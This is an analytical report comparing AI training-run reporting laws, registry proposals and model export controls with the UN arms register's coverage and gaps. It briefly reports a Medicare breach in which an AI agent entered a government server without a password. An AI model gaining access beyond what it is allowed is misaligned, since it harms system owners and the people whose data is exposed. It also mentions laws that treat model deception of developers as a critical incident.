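The European Union's AI Act has the clearest surviving duty to report a training run. When a general-purpose model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. This period can start before training ends, because *Article 52* also applies once "it becomes known that it will be met". A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate models that no provider has reported. The Commission also publishes an email address for notifications, which would have helped in the Medicare case.

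The Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company trains elsewhere and keeps for its own use. It also doesn't require providers to list the foreign parties that receive a model's weights.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended, focus mainly on safety plans and incidents. Both require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. California also requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither state requires a general list of training runs.

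| | US order and proposed rule | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who reports | Developers and cluster owners | Providers of models | Developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
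| What | Training, weights, security, test results | Models over the threshold; serious incidents | Safety framework, new models, internal risks, critical incidents | Safety framework, incidents |
| To whom | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public and the state emergency office | The public and the state financial regulator |
| How fast | Every quarter | Two weeks for models | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours for incidents |
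| Public? | No | A list of models, but not the notifications | Frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports | Frameworks, but not routinely incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

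The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is €300 million, which is enough to affect the calculation above. California's maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the threshold for a large developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The law counts an incident as critical if, for example, loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach injured nobody, and OpenAI's account of it doesn't describe that kind of deception. A duty to report can fail to cover a case like this because of how it defines an incident, even if the deadline is short and the fine is large.

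It is too early to say how well these laws work. The European Commission says that a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have said how many companies answered its survey either. California's emergency office is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027. Until such figures appear, outsiders can't calculate what share of the companies required to report have done so.

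The state laws also face federal opposition. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that seeks to counter state regulation of AI, and a March 2026 framework that recommends that Congress adopt a single federal approach. The December order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override the state laws. If it did so without replacing them, the United States would have no general requirement for frontier developers to report.

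### Proposals for a registry

Some proposals go further than the state laws. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for developers to register their largest models with a government agency and disclose in confidence how they built them. They wanted governments to have basic information about the technology before deciding how else to regulate it. Their proposal is the closest in spirit to the arms register, although the information would go to one government and not to the public.

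*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) focuses on information about risk, such as dangerous capabilities that a developer discovers. It proposes varying the amount of detail by recipient. A government might learn exactly how a model could help someone build a weapon, while other developers and the public would learn only enough to take precautions. In the arms register, by contrast, every government and member of the public sees the same published return.

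Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined much more demanding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

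David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies favour rules they can afford and their challengers can't. The charge deserves to be taken seriously, especially since the two companies that told the Australian inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting are among the market leaders. But it applies more to testing and the power to block training than to reporting. A challenger that has to file a form can still train its model. California also reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small new developer escapes most of them.

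### Costs, secrets and ageing thresholds

The form should be cheap for a company that trains frontier models to fill in, but gathering the information for it may be expensive. The week before the Australian inquiry's hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare breach, according to Information Age. A register of training runs would take much less work, since developers already plan and pay for the computing they use. Costs also rise when each jurisdiction has its own definitions and deadlines. A developer active in Europe, California and New York already faces two compute thresholds and several deadlines for reporting incidents.

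Companies also have good reason to worry about secrets. Plans for the next six months of training would be valuable to a competitor, and details of where a company keeps its weights and how it protects them would be valuable to a thief. The American rule would have kept all of this confidential, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But confidentiality depends on the government's own security, and the Medicare case showed that an AI agent can get into a government server without a password. Confidentiality also removes one of the arms register's main advantages, that anyone can compare the returns.

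The objection that a fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones is harder to answer. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after about 27 months a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵, and would no longer have to report in California. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more companies cross any fixed threshold with models that are no longer remarkable.

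Regulators can revise the threshold. The Commerce Department expected to update its technical conditions, and the EU's threshold is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if it knows they exist. The arms register's thresholds have also come down, but slowly. The minimum for warships took about 15 years to reach its present level. If the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated continued, the compute needed for a given performance would fall more than twentyfold in the three years between meetings of the register's expert group.

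## The case that AI models cannot be registered like weapons

Supporters of voluntary and mandatory reporting disagree about how to get developers to file reports, but both assume the reports would be useful. A third view is that even if every country and developer reported faithfully, outsiders would learn little about who can use which model, because model weights behave too differently from tanks. No published author appears to have made this case against the UN Register itself, so most of the comparisons here are inferences.

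### Copies without a shipment

Exporting a tank means loading it onto a ship or train, declaring it to customs and unloading it, often where a satellite or bystander can photograph it. Exporting a model's weights leaves far less evidence. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 11 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, with no customs declaration, and to an outsider the transfer would look like any other encrypted traffic. The sender also keeps its own copy, so even an inspection of its servers wouldn't show that anything had left.

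The Register's main protection against omissions is that both the exporter and the importer are asked to report each transfer. When Poland stopped reporting its arms imports, journalists could still look for the tanks in South Korea's report. This protection is weaker for AI models. It could work just as well for weights that a company openly licenses to a foreign customer, since both sides have a contract to report from, but it would fail if both sides wanted secrecy, or if a thief took the weights and the developer never noticed. In either case, outsiders would have no physical shipment to look for, as they would with tanks.

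The difference is partly one of degree. The Register already covers shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which are small enough to fit several in a van. States report them, and no one assumes that the reports capture smuggling.

### Companies hold the weights

Governments can fill in the Register's form because arms exporters generally need a licence, so some ministry has records to count from. Most governments have no such records for AI models, because a developer can usually license its weights abroad without asking anyone. A government that wanted to report the transfer would first have to find out about it.

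Private companies make many of the weapons in the Register, including the F-35s in the American and Danish returns, which weakens the objection that AI models are privately developed. Governments get the information about these weapons from the companies by law, and could do the same with AI developers.

It is harder to say which government should report the transfer of an AI model. A French company might train a model on rented machines in the United States and store the weights in Sweden. Any of the three countries could plausibly go in the Register's column for the state of origin, so several governments might report the same transfer, or none might.

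### Open releases and internet access

An open-weight release reaches every country with an internet connection at once. It is the easiest kind of transfer to detect, because the developer announces it. But its register entry would name no recipient and would make later entries for the same model almost pointless.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in a way that arms exports often aren't. A state that sells tanks keeps some influence over the buyer, who will want ammunition and spare parts. Published weights need no such supplies, and the developer can't recall them.

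Internet access is nearly the reverse, because the customer uses a model without ever holding it. That use can end quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

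A foreign government or company with internet access to a model can use it to write software, do research or look for security flaws without receiving the weights. The provider can end that access, whereas no arms exporter could have switched off Iraq's tanks in August 1990, and this is a fair reason for a register of transfers to leave internet access out. But a count of weight transfers is then a much worse guide to who can use a model than a count of deliveries is to who can use tanks, which are useful only to whoever has them.

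### Training on another model's answers

Developers can also use distillation to reproduce much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. They collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions, remove the bad answers, and train a smaller "student" model to predict the rest token by token.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how well smaller models can learn from a larger model's answers. It used its R1 model to produce most of about 800,000 training examples, then trained six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved only 47 percent.

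By the rule of thumb, the training took less than 10²² FLOP, under a thousandth of the EU's threshold, even if each example was 10,000 tokens long and the student went through the whole set five times. Alibaba had trained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, also below the threshold. So a register that used this threshold would have recorded neither run, and there was no transfer of R1's weights to record.

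DeepSeek had advantages that an outsider copying a closed model would lack. It could read all of R1's written reasoning, whereas developers of closed models often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and many forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. High scores in mathematics also don't prove that the student model matched R1 at everything else. An outsider's copy would probably be worse and narrower than the original, but it might be good enough to matter.

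Weapons can also be copied, but more slowly than AI models. The Soviet Union copied the American Sidewinder missile after China recovered one in 1958, and a register would have recorded no transfer. But the Soviet Union still needed engineers and factories to build each copy.

### Models age faster than tanks

Progress in training methods makes old register entries obsolete, as well as old thresholds. A tank delivered in 1992 may still be in service, and a neighbouring state would still want to know about it, but a model that was at the frontier three years ago may now be weaker than one anybody can download.

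The Register has a mild version of this problem. Readers of the British return could tell the wartime Cromwell from the Challenger 2s only because Britain filled in the optional description. An AI register would need to require the equivalent details, including the training date, the compute and some standard test results. Readers would also have to judge each entry against other models from the same year.

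### The Register's gaps in production

The Register also has trouble with weapons that never cross a border in finished form. Under licensed production, a foreign supplier provides designs, parts or know-how, and the buyer's factories make or assemble the weapon. For example, India ordered 272 Su-30MKI fighters from Russia, but its state-owned aircraft maker assembled more than 200 of them at home. UNIDIR explains that states don't report weapons made this way as international transfers, because no complete weapon crosses a border.

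The closest AI equivalent is when a company takes another developer's published weights, trains them further on its own data and releases the result as its own. A register might record the original release, but the new model would look like a domestic product.

National production is a larger gap, with only four states supplying figures for 2021. Domestic training runs present the same problem, because the country gains a capability without receiving a finished product from abroad, so no foreign government has a delivery to report. The inputs may well be imported, but the Register counts complete weapons, not the steel and engines that go into them, and a register of model transfers would likewise omit the chips.

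According to UNIDIR, the only change any expert group has recommended on reporting national production is a reference form, proposed in 2022, for states that choose to report it. Holtom and colleagues think that giving production the same status as trade might not raise participation much, but would show more accurately how states arm themselves. The second point matters more for AI, because the leading countries build their best models at home.

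The Register still has some use despite these gaps, because many countries buy complete weapons from abroad. With AI, however, exports to a named foreign buyer are a fairly small part of the whole, because the leading closed models mostly stay on their developers' servers and open-weight models are available to everybody.

### American attempts to define a model export

Governments have nevertheless tried to define what it means to export a model. The US Commerce Department made the first broad American attempt in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close partner countries. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, so more closed models would have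 become exempt as open models improved.

The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. No general control on weights appears to have replaced it.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was instead an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular products. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country of the Mythos and Fable models. This included release to any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee. The law firm called it unprecedented to extend export controls to both models and access to them.

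An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the order raises the unsettled question of whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. If so, a register of exports would have to cover every foreign customer of every American model, and listing them individually would be unworkable. Totals by country might be feasible, but they would measure sales of a service rather than deliveries of individual weapons, such as the four F-35As delivered to Denmark.

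### China's draft of October 2026

By contrast, China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Some would be banned outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence.

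In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, a spokesperson said the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Providing access through websites, apps and programming interfaces does not count as an export.

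Neither does "lightweight" installation on a user's own device, which is odd, because a phone that runs a model by itself has to contain the model's weights. The ministry may regard small models as harmless, or assume their weights are hard to extract.

The draft's controls do not cover technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source release, including open-weight models. A new open-source release of restricted technology would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically, so a company could export more or less as soon as it had reported. The ministry also said it would remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, which would partly address the problem of ageing.

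For the purposes of a register, the temporary measure that came with the draft is more interesting than the draft itself. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, names three situations that require this:

- transferring ownership of the technology to a party abroad
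- licensing technology held in China for use abroad
- a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China

The third can apply even if the weights never move, much like the Register's rule for stored tanks.

The exporter must give details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. Some of this goes beyond the UN Register, whose form has no column for price or purpose. But the exporter sends these details to the ministry before the export, whereas states send the UN their returns afterwards for publication. Exporters also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

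*China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration in the system by 22 October for open releases and overseas licensing. So a government can get developers to register open-weight releases within a week. It is less clear what a developer should enter as the recipient of an open release, since anyone can download it.

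China may still restrict foreign access to its most advanced AI models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that officials had discussed doing so.

### What the definitions would record of one release

The table shows what each set of rules would cover if an American developer had just trained a large model and could either publish the weights or keep them closed. In the second column, the developer has received a letter from Commerce like Anthropic's. In the third, the developer is Chinese and the model contains restricted technology.

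| Event | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Letter like Anthropic's (2026) | China's draft (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer publishes the weights | No | Probably, before release | Yes, with an automatic licence |
| A foreign company downloads the published weights and builds its own model on them | No | Unclear | No |
| Foreign customers use the published model on the developer's servers | No | Yes | No |
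| The developer keeps the model closed and copies it to its own servers abroad | Yes, if above 10²⁶ operations, but an exception could apply | Yes | Yes, possibly with an automatic licence |
| The developer keeps the model closed and licenses the weights to one foreign company | Yes, if above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes |

Only the last event resembles an ordinary arms export, and the rules agree most about it. The open release would leave no record under the 2025 rule and a single entry under China's. None of the three would reliably show who ended up using the model.

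### Chips, buildings and contracts

Defenders of a register can reply that AI depends on hardware, which is much easier to count than model weights. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips would need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, and somebody would have to buy or rent them.

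Governments already regulate this hardware. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A government can count licence applications for chips, much as it can for arms.

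A company that licenses weights to a foreign customer, or sells a foreign government large-scale access, will also have a signed agreement and invoices. A register could therefore list big computing sites, major training runs and signed agreements without tracking every copy of every model.

This reply works well for the largest training runs and for closed models with named customers. It works less well for models that companies derive from someone else's work. By the same arithmetic, a distillation run of 10²² operations would need only three H100s for 100 days. A data centre's chip count also doesn't show which models it trains, or whether it is training any, since the same chips can run finished models for customers.

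## Which states report to the arms register, which do not, and why

Nearly every government has reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms at some point, but only a minority have done so for any recent year. The Dutch delegate who introduced the latest resolution on the Register said that 175 countries had reported at least once, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). That leaves 18 of the UN's 193 members that never have. Fewer than 80 countries have reported for any year since 2021.

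Supporters of a voluntary register can answer that when importers don't report, exporters name them in their own reports. The strength of this answer depends on which countries don't report and why. It weakened in January 2026, when the United States, the largest exporter, ordered its withdrawal from the UN register.

### How many states report

Wezeman counted 124 returns for 2001, the most for any year. The number stayed above 100 until 2006, then dropped below the level of the Register's first years and fell to 45 for 2016. It has partly recovered since, but published counts differ on how far because they were made differently.

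Some counts of returns go by the year the UN received them, and others by the year the weapons moved, which is usually the year before. UNODA's yearbook counts by year of receipt, giving 74 submissions in 2023 and 65 in 2024, and the figure of 75 for 2025 is counted the same way. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, counts by the year the weapons moved and shows a smaller dip, from 79 returns for 2022 to 72 for 2023.

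The date of the count matters even more, because many governments file late. The UN's yearly report contained returns from 36 states for 2017. Wezeman found four more, from Austria, Moldova, Monaco and Mongolia, in a discontinued UN database that was still online. Another eight states, including China, France and India, filed after the UN had compiled its report. That brought the total to 48 by March 2019, a third more than the official report contained.

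| Year of transfers | Earlier count | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | | 124 |
| 2017 | 36 (UN yearly report) | 48 (March 2019) |
| 2021 | About 40 (first count) | 65 (August 2026) |
| 2022 | 74 (October 2024) | 79 (August 2026) |
| 2023 | | 72 (August 2026) |
| 2024 | 68 (October 2025) | 76 (August 2026) |
| 2025 | | 72 (August 2026) |

The August 2026 figures combine returns from the two places where UNODA publishes them, its online database and its website. For 2022, 64 returns were in the database and 15 more were only on the website, so the database alone was missing almost a fifth of them.

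The latest figure is 72 returns for 2025, nearly all of which must have arrived in 2026. Nijs counted them less than three months after the deadline, so the total will probably rise. The American withdrawal has not led other states to leave in large numbers.

### Europe and everywhere else

Few states outside Europe reported to the Register for 2017. Three-quarters of the returns came from Europe, and 12 of the 146 UN members in the other five regions reported.

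The figures for 2024 are better. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed the 68 states that had reported for that year by 5 October 2025. The right-hand side of this table groups them by SIPRI's regions, which put Türkiye in the Middle East.

| Region | UN members | Returns for 2017 | Share | Returns for 2024 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 47 | 36 | 77% | 34 | 72% |
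| Americas | 35 | 4 | 11% | 15 | 43% |
| Middle East | 15 | 1 | 7% | 4 | 27% |
| Oceania | 14 | 1 | 7% | 3 | 21% |
| Africa | 54 | 1 | 2% | 8 | 15% |
| Asia | 28 | 5 | 18% | 4 | 14% |
| World | 193 | 48 | 25% | 68 | 35% |

Countries outside Europe accounted for all of the net growth, with their returns almost tripling from 12 to 34. Half of that growth was in the Americas. The UN's 2025 expert group, whose report Stimson quotes, found that reporting from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean had risen partly because the UN now reuses reports that governments submit under the Arms Trade Treaty.

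Reporting is still thin outside Europe, but it is no longer almost absent. Since 2017 it has become more common in the Americas and slightly less common in Asia. The Asian figure is sensitive to late returns, though. India reported late for 2017 and was missing from the 2024 list in October 2025. Eight more returns for 2024 arrived over the following ten months, and some may have come from Asia.

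A table like this also gives Monaco the same weight as Saudi Arabia. Which countries buy the arms matters more for judging how much of the trade the Register records.

### The largest importers

Of the ten largest arms importers in 2013–17, India, China and Australia reported to the register for 2017, while Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Iraq, Pakistan and Vietnam did not. The ten took 52 percent of the world's imports of major arms in those five years, and the three that reported took 20 percent. Between two and five of the ten reported for each year from 2013 to 2017, while at least eight of the ten largest exporters reported every year.

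Reporting has recovered since then, but not in this group. Only China and Australia were among the 68 states that had reported for 2024 by October 2025, and Stimson's description of China's report mentions only exports. The ranking is several years old, and some newer large buyers do report, including Ukraine, which has received huge quantities of weapons since 2022 and reported for 2024. But most of the countries that have started or resumed reporting, such as Benin, Guyana and Palau, buy few major weapons. The share of states that report has therefore grown much more than the share of import volume that gets reported.

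Some importers also file a return without reporting any imports. For 2017, 33 of the countries that exporters named as recipients sent the UN a return. Of these, 18 reported imports and 15 said they had imported nothing. Differences over dates and definitions probably explain some of these discrepancies, but Wezeman concludes that importers' data covers well under half of the global arms trade.

Importers have weaker reasons to report than exporters do. An importer in a tense region reveals its purchases to its neighbours by reporting, and learns nothing about theirs if they don't report. It may also consider reporting redundant because its supplier will disclose the sale anyway. Wezeman finds that participation is particularly low in regions with conflicts and high tensions, and that it has been low in Africa and the Middle East since the Register began.

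Tension alone can't explain which states report. India and China have fought over their border, and both reported for 2017. Israel was the only one of the ten largest exporters that didn't report for 2017, but by October 2025 it had filed its report for 2024, during a regional war.

### Countries with nothing to declare

Most of the fall in participation after 2001 seems to have little to do with secrecy, because it came from countries that had no transfers to report. Nil returns, which declare no transfers, fell from 59 percent of submissions in 2000–2003 to 10 percent for 2020. If the 59 percent share held for 2001, about 73 of that year's 124 returns were nil and 51 reported transfers. If 2020 drew 48 returns, as 2017 did, about five were nil and 43 reported transfers.

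On these figures, annual nil returns fell by 68 and returns that reported something fell by only eight, so nil returns would account for roughly nine-tenths of the decline. If there were 40 returns for 2020 instead of 48, nil returns would still account for more than four-fifths.

The decline looks less serious given that the missing returns would have listed no weapons. But it still did damage, because a country with something to conceal can now skip its report without standing out from the dozens that stopped bothering to file.

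These states may have stopped because small governments often lack an official whose job is to file the return, so reporting can end when one person changes jobs. Stimson's advice to governments about the Arms Trade Treaty recommends handover procedures, training for new employees and a named person responsible for reporting, which suggests that these arrangements are fragile. In Oceania, one state reported for 2014, five for 2015 and none for 2016, which looks more like administrative accident than a change of policy by four or five governments.

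Language may be another obstacle. The Register's online database and its main guidelines are not yet available in all six official UN languages, and the latest resolution asks the Secretary-General to have them translated. Stimson reports that UNODA and UNIDIR first offered their training workshops in French and Spanish in 2025.

A shortage of staff explains only some of the failures to report, however. For 2017, 18 UN members sent data on their arms transfers to the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat but not to the Register, although the two forms are almost identical. Seven states likewise reported to the OSCE but not to the UN. These governments had already done most of the work needed to report to the Register. As of October 2025, 14 UN members, including Nigeria, the Philippines and Croatia, were in the same position for 2024. Some of their reports may only have been waiting to be processed,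 since Malta was among the 14 and had authorised the UN to reuse its report.

A shortage of staff cannot explain why Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not report to the register, since both run large defence ministries and buy enough weapons to need careful records of them.

### Small arms

The Register's seven categories leave out the weapons that matter most to many countries. A government worried about rifles crossing its borders has little interest in a list of tanks and warships, and if it has bought none, its report is blank. This may be one reason participation in Africa has always been low.

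Returns for 2024 give the idea some support. Stimson describes ten states that kept their Arms Trade Treaty reports private but reported publicly to the Register. Three of these, Latvia, Mauritius and Paraguay, reported only imports of small arms or light weapons. If the Register had covered only the seven main categories, each could only have filed a nil return or not reported at all.

Adding small arms to the form gave some governments something to report, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded many to start reporting, at least until other changes made it easier. The UN was already inviting states to report small arms when participation fell below 100 in 2007, and two of the worst years for participation on record followed the "seven plus one" formula of 2016.

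### The governments that object

Some governments refuse on principle to report, and a recent vote shows which ones. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its three-yearly resolution on the Register by 150 votes to none, with 25 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The founding resolution of 1991 also passed with 150 votes in favour, but with only two abstentions.

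The Assembly's disarmament committee had voted on the text on 4 November, with almost the same result, 149 to none with 25 abstentions. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names the states that abstained. Nineteen were Arab states, and the other six were Cuba, Equatorial Guinea, Iran, Kenya, Nicaragua and Uganda.

Morocco said that the Arab Group supported transparency but objected to the Register covering only conventional arms. The group had asked for the vote because it believed states should also share information about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

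The Arab Group has a real argument for wanting the Register to cover nuclear weapons. Most Arab states buy their major weapons abroad, so the Register would expose much of what they have. Israel makes many of its own weapons and is widely believed to have nuclear ones, and a list of imports and exports reveals neither. But adding nuclear weapons to the Register wouldn't fix this by itself, because states don't sell each other nuclear warheads and there would be no transfers to record. The demand only makes sense as a demand for reports on what states hold and produce, which the Register has only ever invited.

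It is also hard to tell whether a wider Register would bring these governments in. The same Arab states abstained on the paragraph that keeps the Register's scope under review and sets up the next group of experts to consider it. After 30 years of such reviews, they may have concluded that the experts will never recommend what they want. Or their objection to the scope may be a respectable excuse, and they would not report even if the Register were widened.

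A second objection concerns the Arms Trade Treaty. Cuba, Egypt and Iran told the committee that they rejected references to the treaty in the resolutions before it. Cuba called the treaty biased towards exporters, Iran complained that it fails to ban arms sales to aggressors, and Egypt said its criteria were too vague. Thirty states, including India, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, abstained on the preamble paragraph that evidently mentions the treaty, but those four and several others then voted for the resolution as a whole. So more states dislike the treaty than dislike the Register, and linking the two creates political opposition even if it produces more reports.

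In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, Russia's delegate called the Register one of the key mechanisms for transparency but was sceptical of attempts to widen its scope. Russia complained that others had used the Register for purposes outside its remit, including to define what an arms embargo covers.

Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Kenya for its abstention, and nothing on record connects the abstention to the arms diversion that Ukraine's 2007 report to the Register helped expose.

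Comparing the committee vote with Stimson's list of returns gives a rough idea of how much silence these objections can explain.

| Vote on 4 November 2025 | States | Had reported for 2024 by 5 October 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | 149 | 65 | 44% |
| Abstained | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Did not vote | 19 | 1 | 5% |

States that abstained on the resolution were much less likely to report, and only two of them, Kuwait and Lebanon, had done so. But most of the states that had not reported expressed support for the Register. Of these 125 states, 84 voted for the resolution and only 23 abstained. By number of governments, objection in principle therefore explains at most a small part of the non-reporting.

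Counting weapons instead of states gives a quite different result. Seven of the ten largest importers of 2013–17 did not report for 2017, and five of those seven abstained in 2025: Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria and Iraq. Pakistan voted in favour, and the record shows no vote by Vietnam. Training workshops and translated forms could bring back many small states without recovering much of the missing trade, because the largest importers that don't report have political reasons not to.

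An AI register might meet the same complaint, though this is an inference. If it asked governments to report the models they receive from abroad but only invited them to report the models they train, countries that depend on foreign models could object, as the Arab states do, that it reveals more about importers than about producers.

### The American withdrawal

The United States voted for the resolution in November 2025, but its delegate dissociated the country from the language on the Arms Trade Treaty and said that the UN should devote no additional resources to the Register. The extra cost would be small, about $870,000 over two years by the committee secretary's figures, for three week-long expert meetings, translations and some technical work.

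Nine weeks later, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the arms register. His memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 66 bodies to leave. The arms register is number 27 of the 31 UN bodies on the list. Trump wrote that taking part in any of the 66 bodies is contrary to American interests and gave no separate reason for leaving the arms register.

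The Register has no membership to resign from. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate or to provide funding, as far as the law permits. In practice, that means not filing the yearly return. A government that disliked the Register could have done the same without announcing it, and a later president could resume reporting just as easily.

It isn't clear whether the United States has filed anything since, because the August 2026 tally gives totals without naming countries. The United States was also missing from Stimson's list for 2024, three months before the order, but its report may just have been late. Its report for 2023 was still circulating at the OSCE in 2025.

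The memorandum does not mention the OSCE, so American officials could go on sharing the same figures there. If they did, people who knew to look there could still find the figures, because the OSCE has made such reports public since 2016. But the figures would no longer appear alongside other countries' in the UN's records.

### How much importers could replace

SIPRI estimates that the United States supplied 42 percent of the world's major arms transfers in 2021–25. Europe received 38 percent of these American exports and the Middle East 33 percent. If the United States stops reporting, its deliveries will appear in the Register only when the buyers report them.

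A rough estimate of how many would still appear comes from multiplying each region's share of American exports by the share of its states that report:

points recovered = 42 × region's share of US exports × region's reporting rate

For Europe at the 2017 rate, this is 42 × 0.38 × 0.77, or about 12 percentage points of world trade. The table shows the same calculation for the other regions, on the assumption that the remaining 29 percent of American exports went to countries that report at the Asian rate.

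| Destination | US exports, as points of world trade | Recovered at 2017 rates | Recovered at 2024 rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 16 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| Middle East | 14 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Elsewhere | 12 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 42 | About 15 | About 17 |

So importers' reports would recover about 17 of the 42 points, and the other 25 would be lost. About two-thirds of the recovered points would come from Europe. If UNODA's estimate that the Register covers 90 percent is right, coverage would fall to about 65 percent.

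The weakest assumption is that states which report buy as much as states which don't. This is clearly wrong in the Middle East, where only Israel, Kuwait, Lebanon and Türkiye reported for 2024, and Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq did not. If the region's returns recovered nothing, the total would drop to about 13 points and coverage to 61 percent. In Europe the assumption could make the estimate too low or too high. The largest buyers may report more reliably than the average state, and if every European importer reported, coverage would reach about 69 percent. But Poland reported for 2024 and left out its imports of major weapons.

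Transfers that only the importer reports will also be harder to check. Denmark's four F-35As appear in both the American and the Danish returns for 2023. A similar delivery in 2026 might appear only in the Danish return, with no second report to compare it against.

The estimate also assumes that every other exporter keeps reporting on time. As of October 2025, the United States, Russia and France, the three largest exporters of 2013–17, had not reported for 2024. France had also filed late for 2017, and some or all of the three may be among the eight states that reported for 2024 after Stimson's count. Without their reports, the Register covers far less than 65 percent of the trade.

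## Whether a legal duty makes states report

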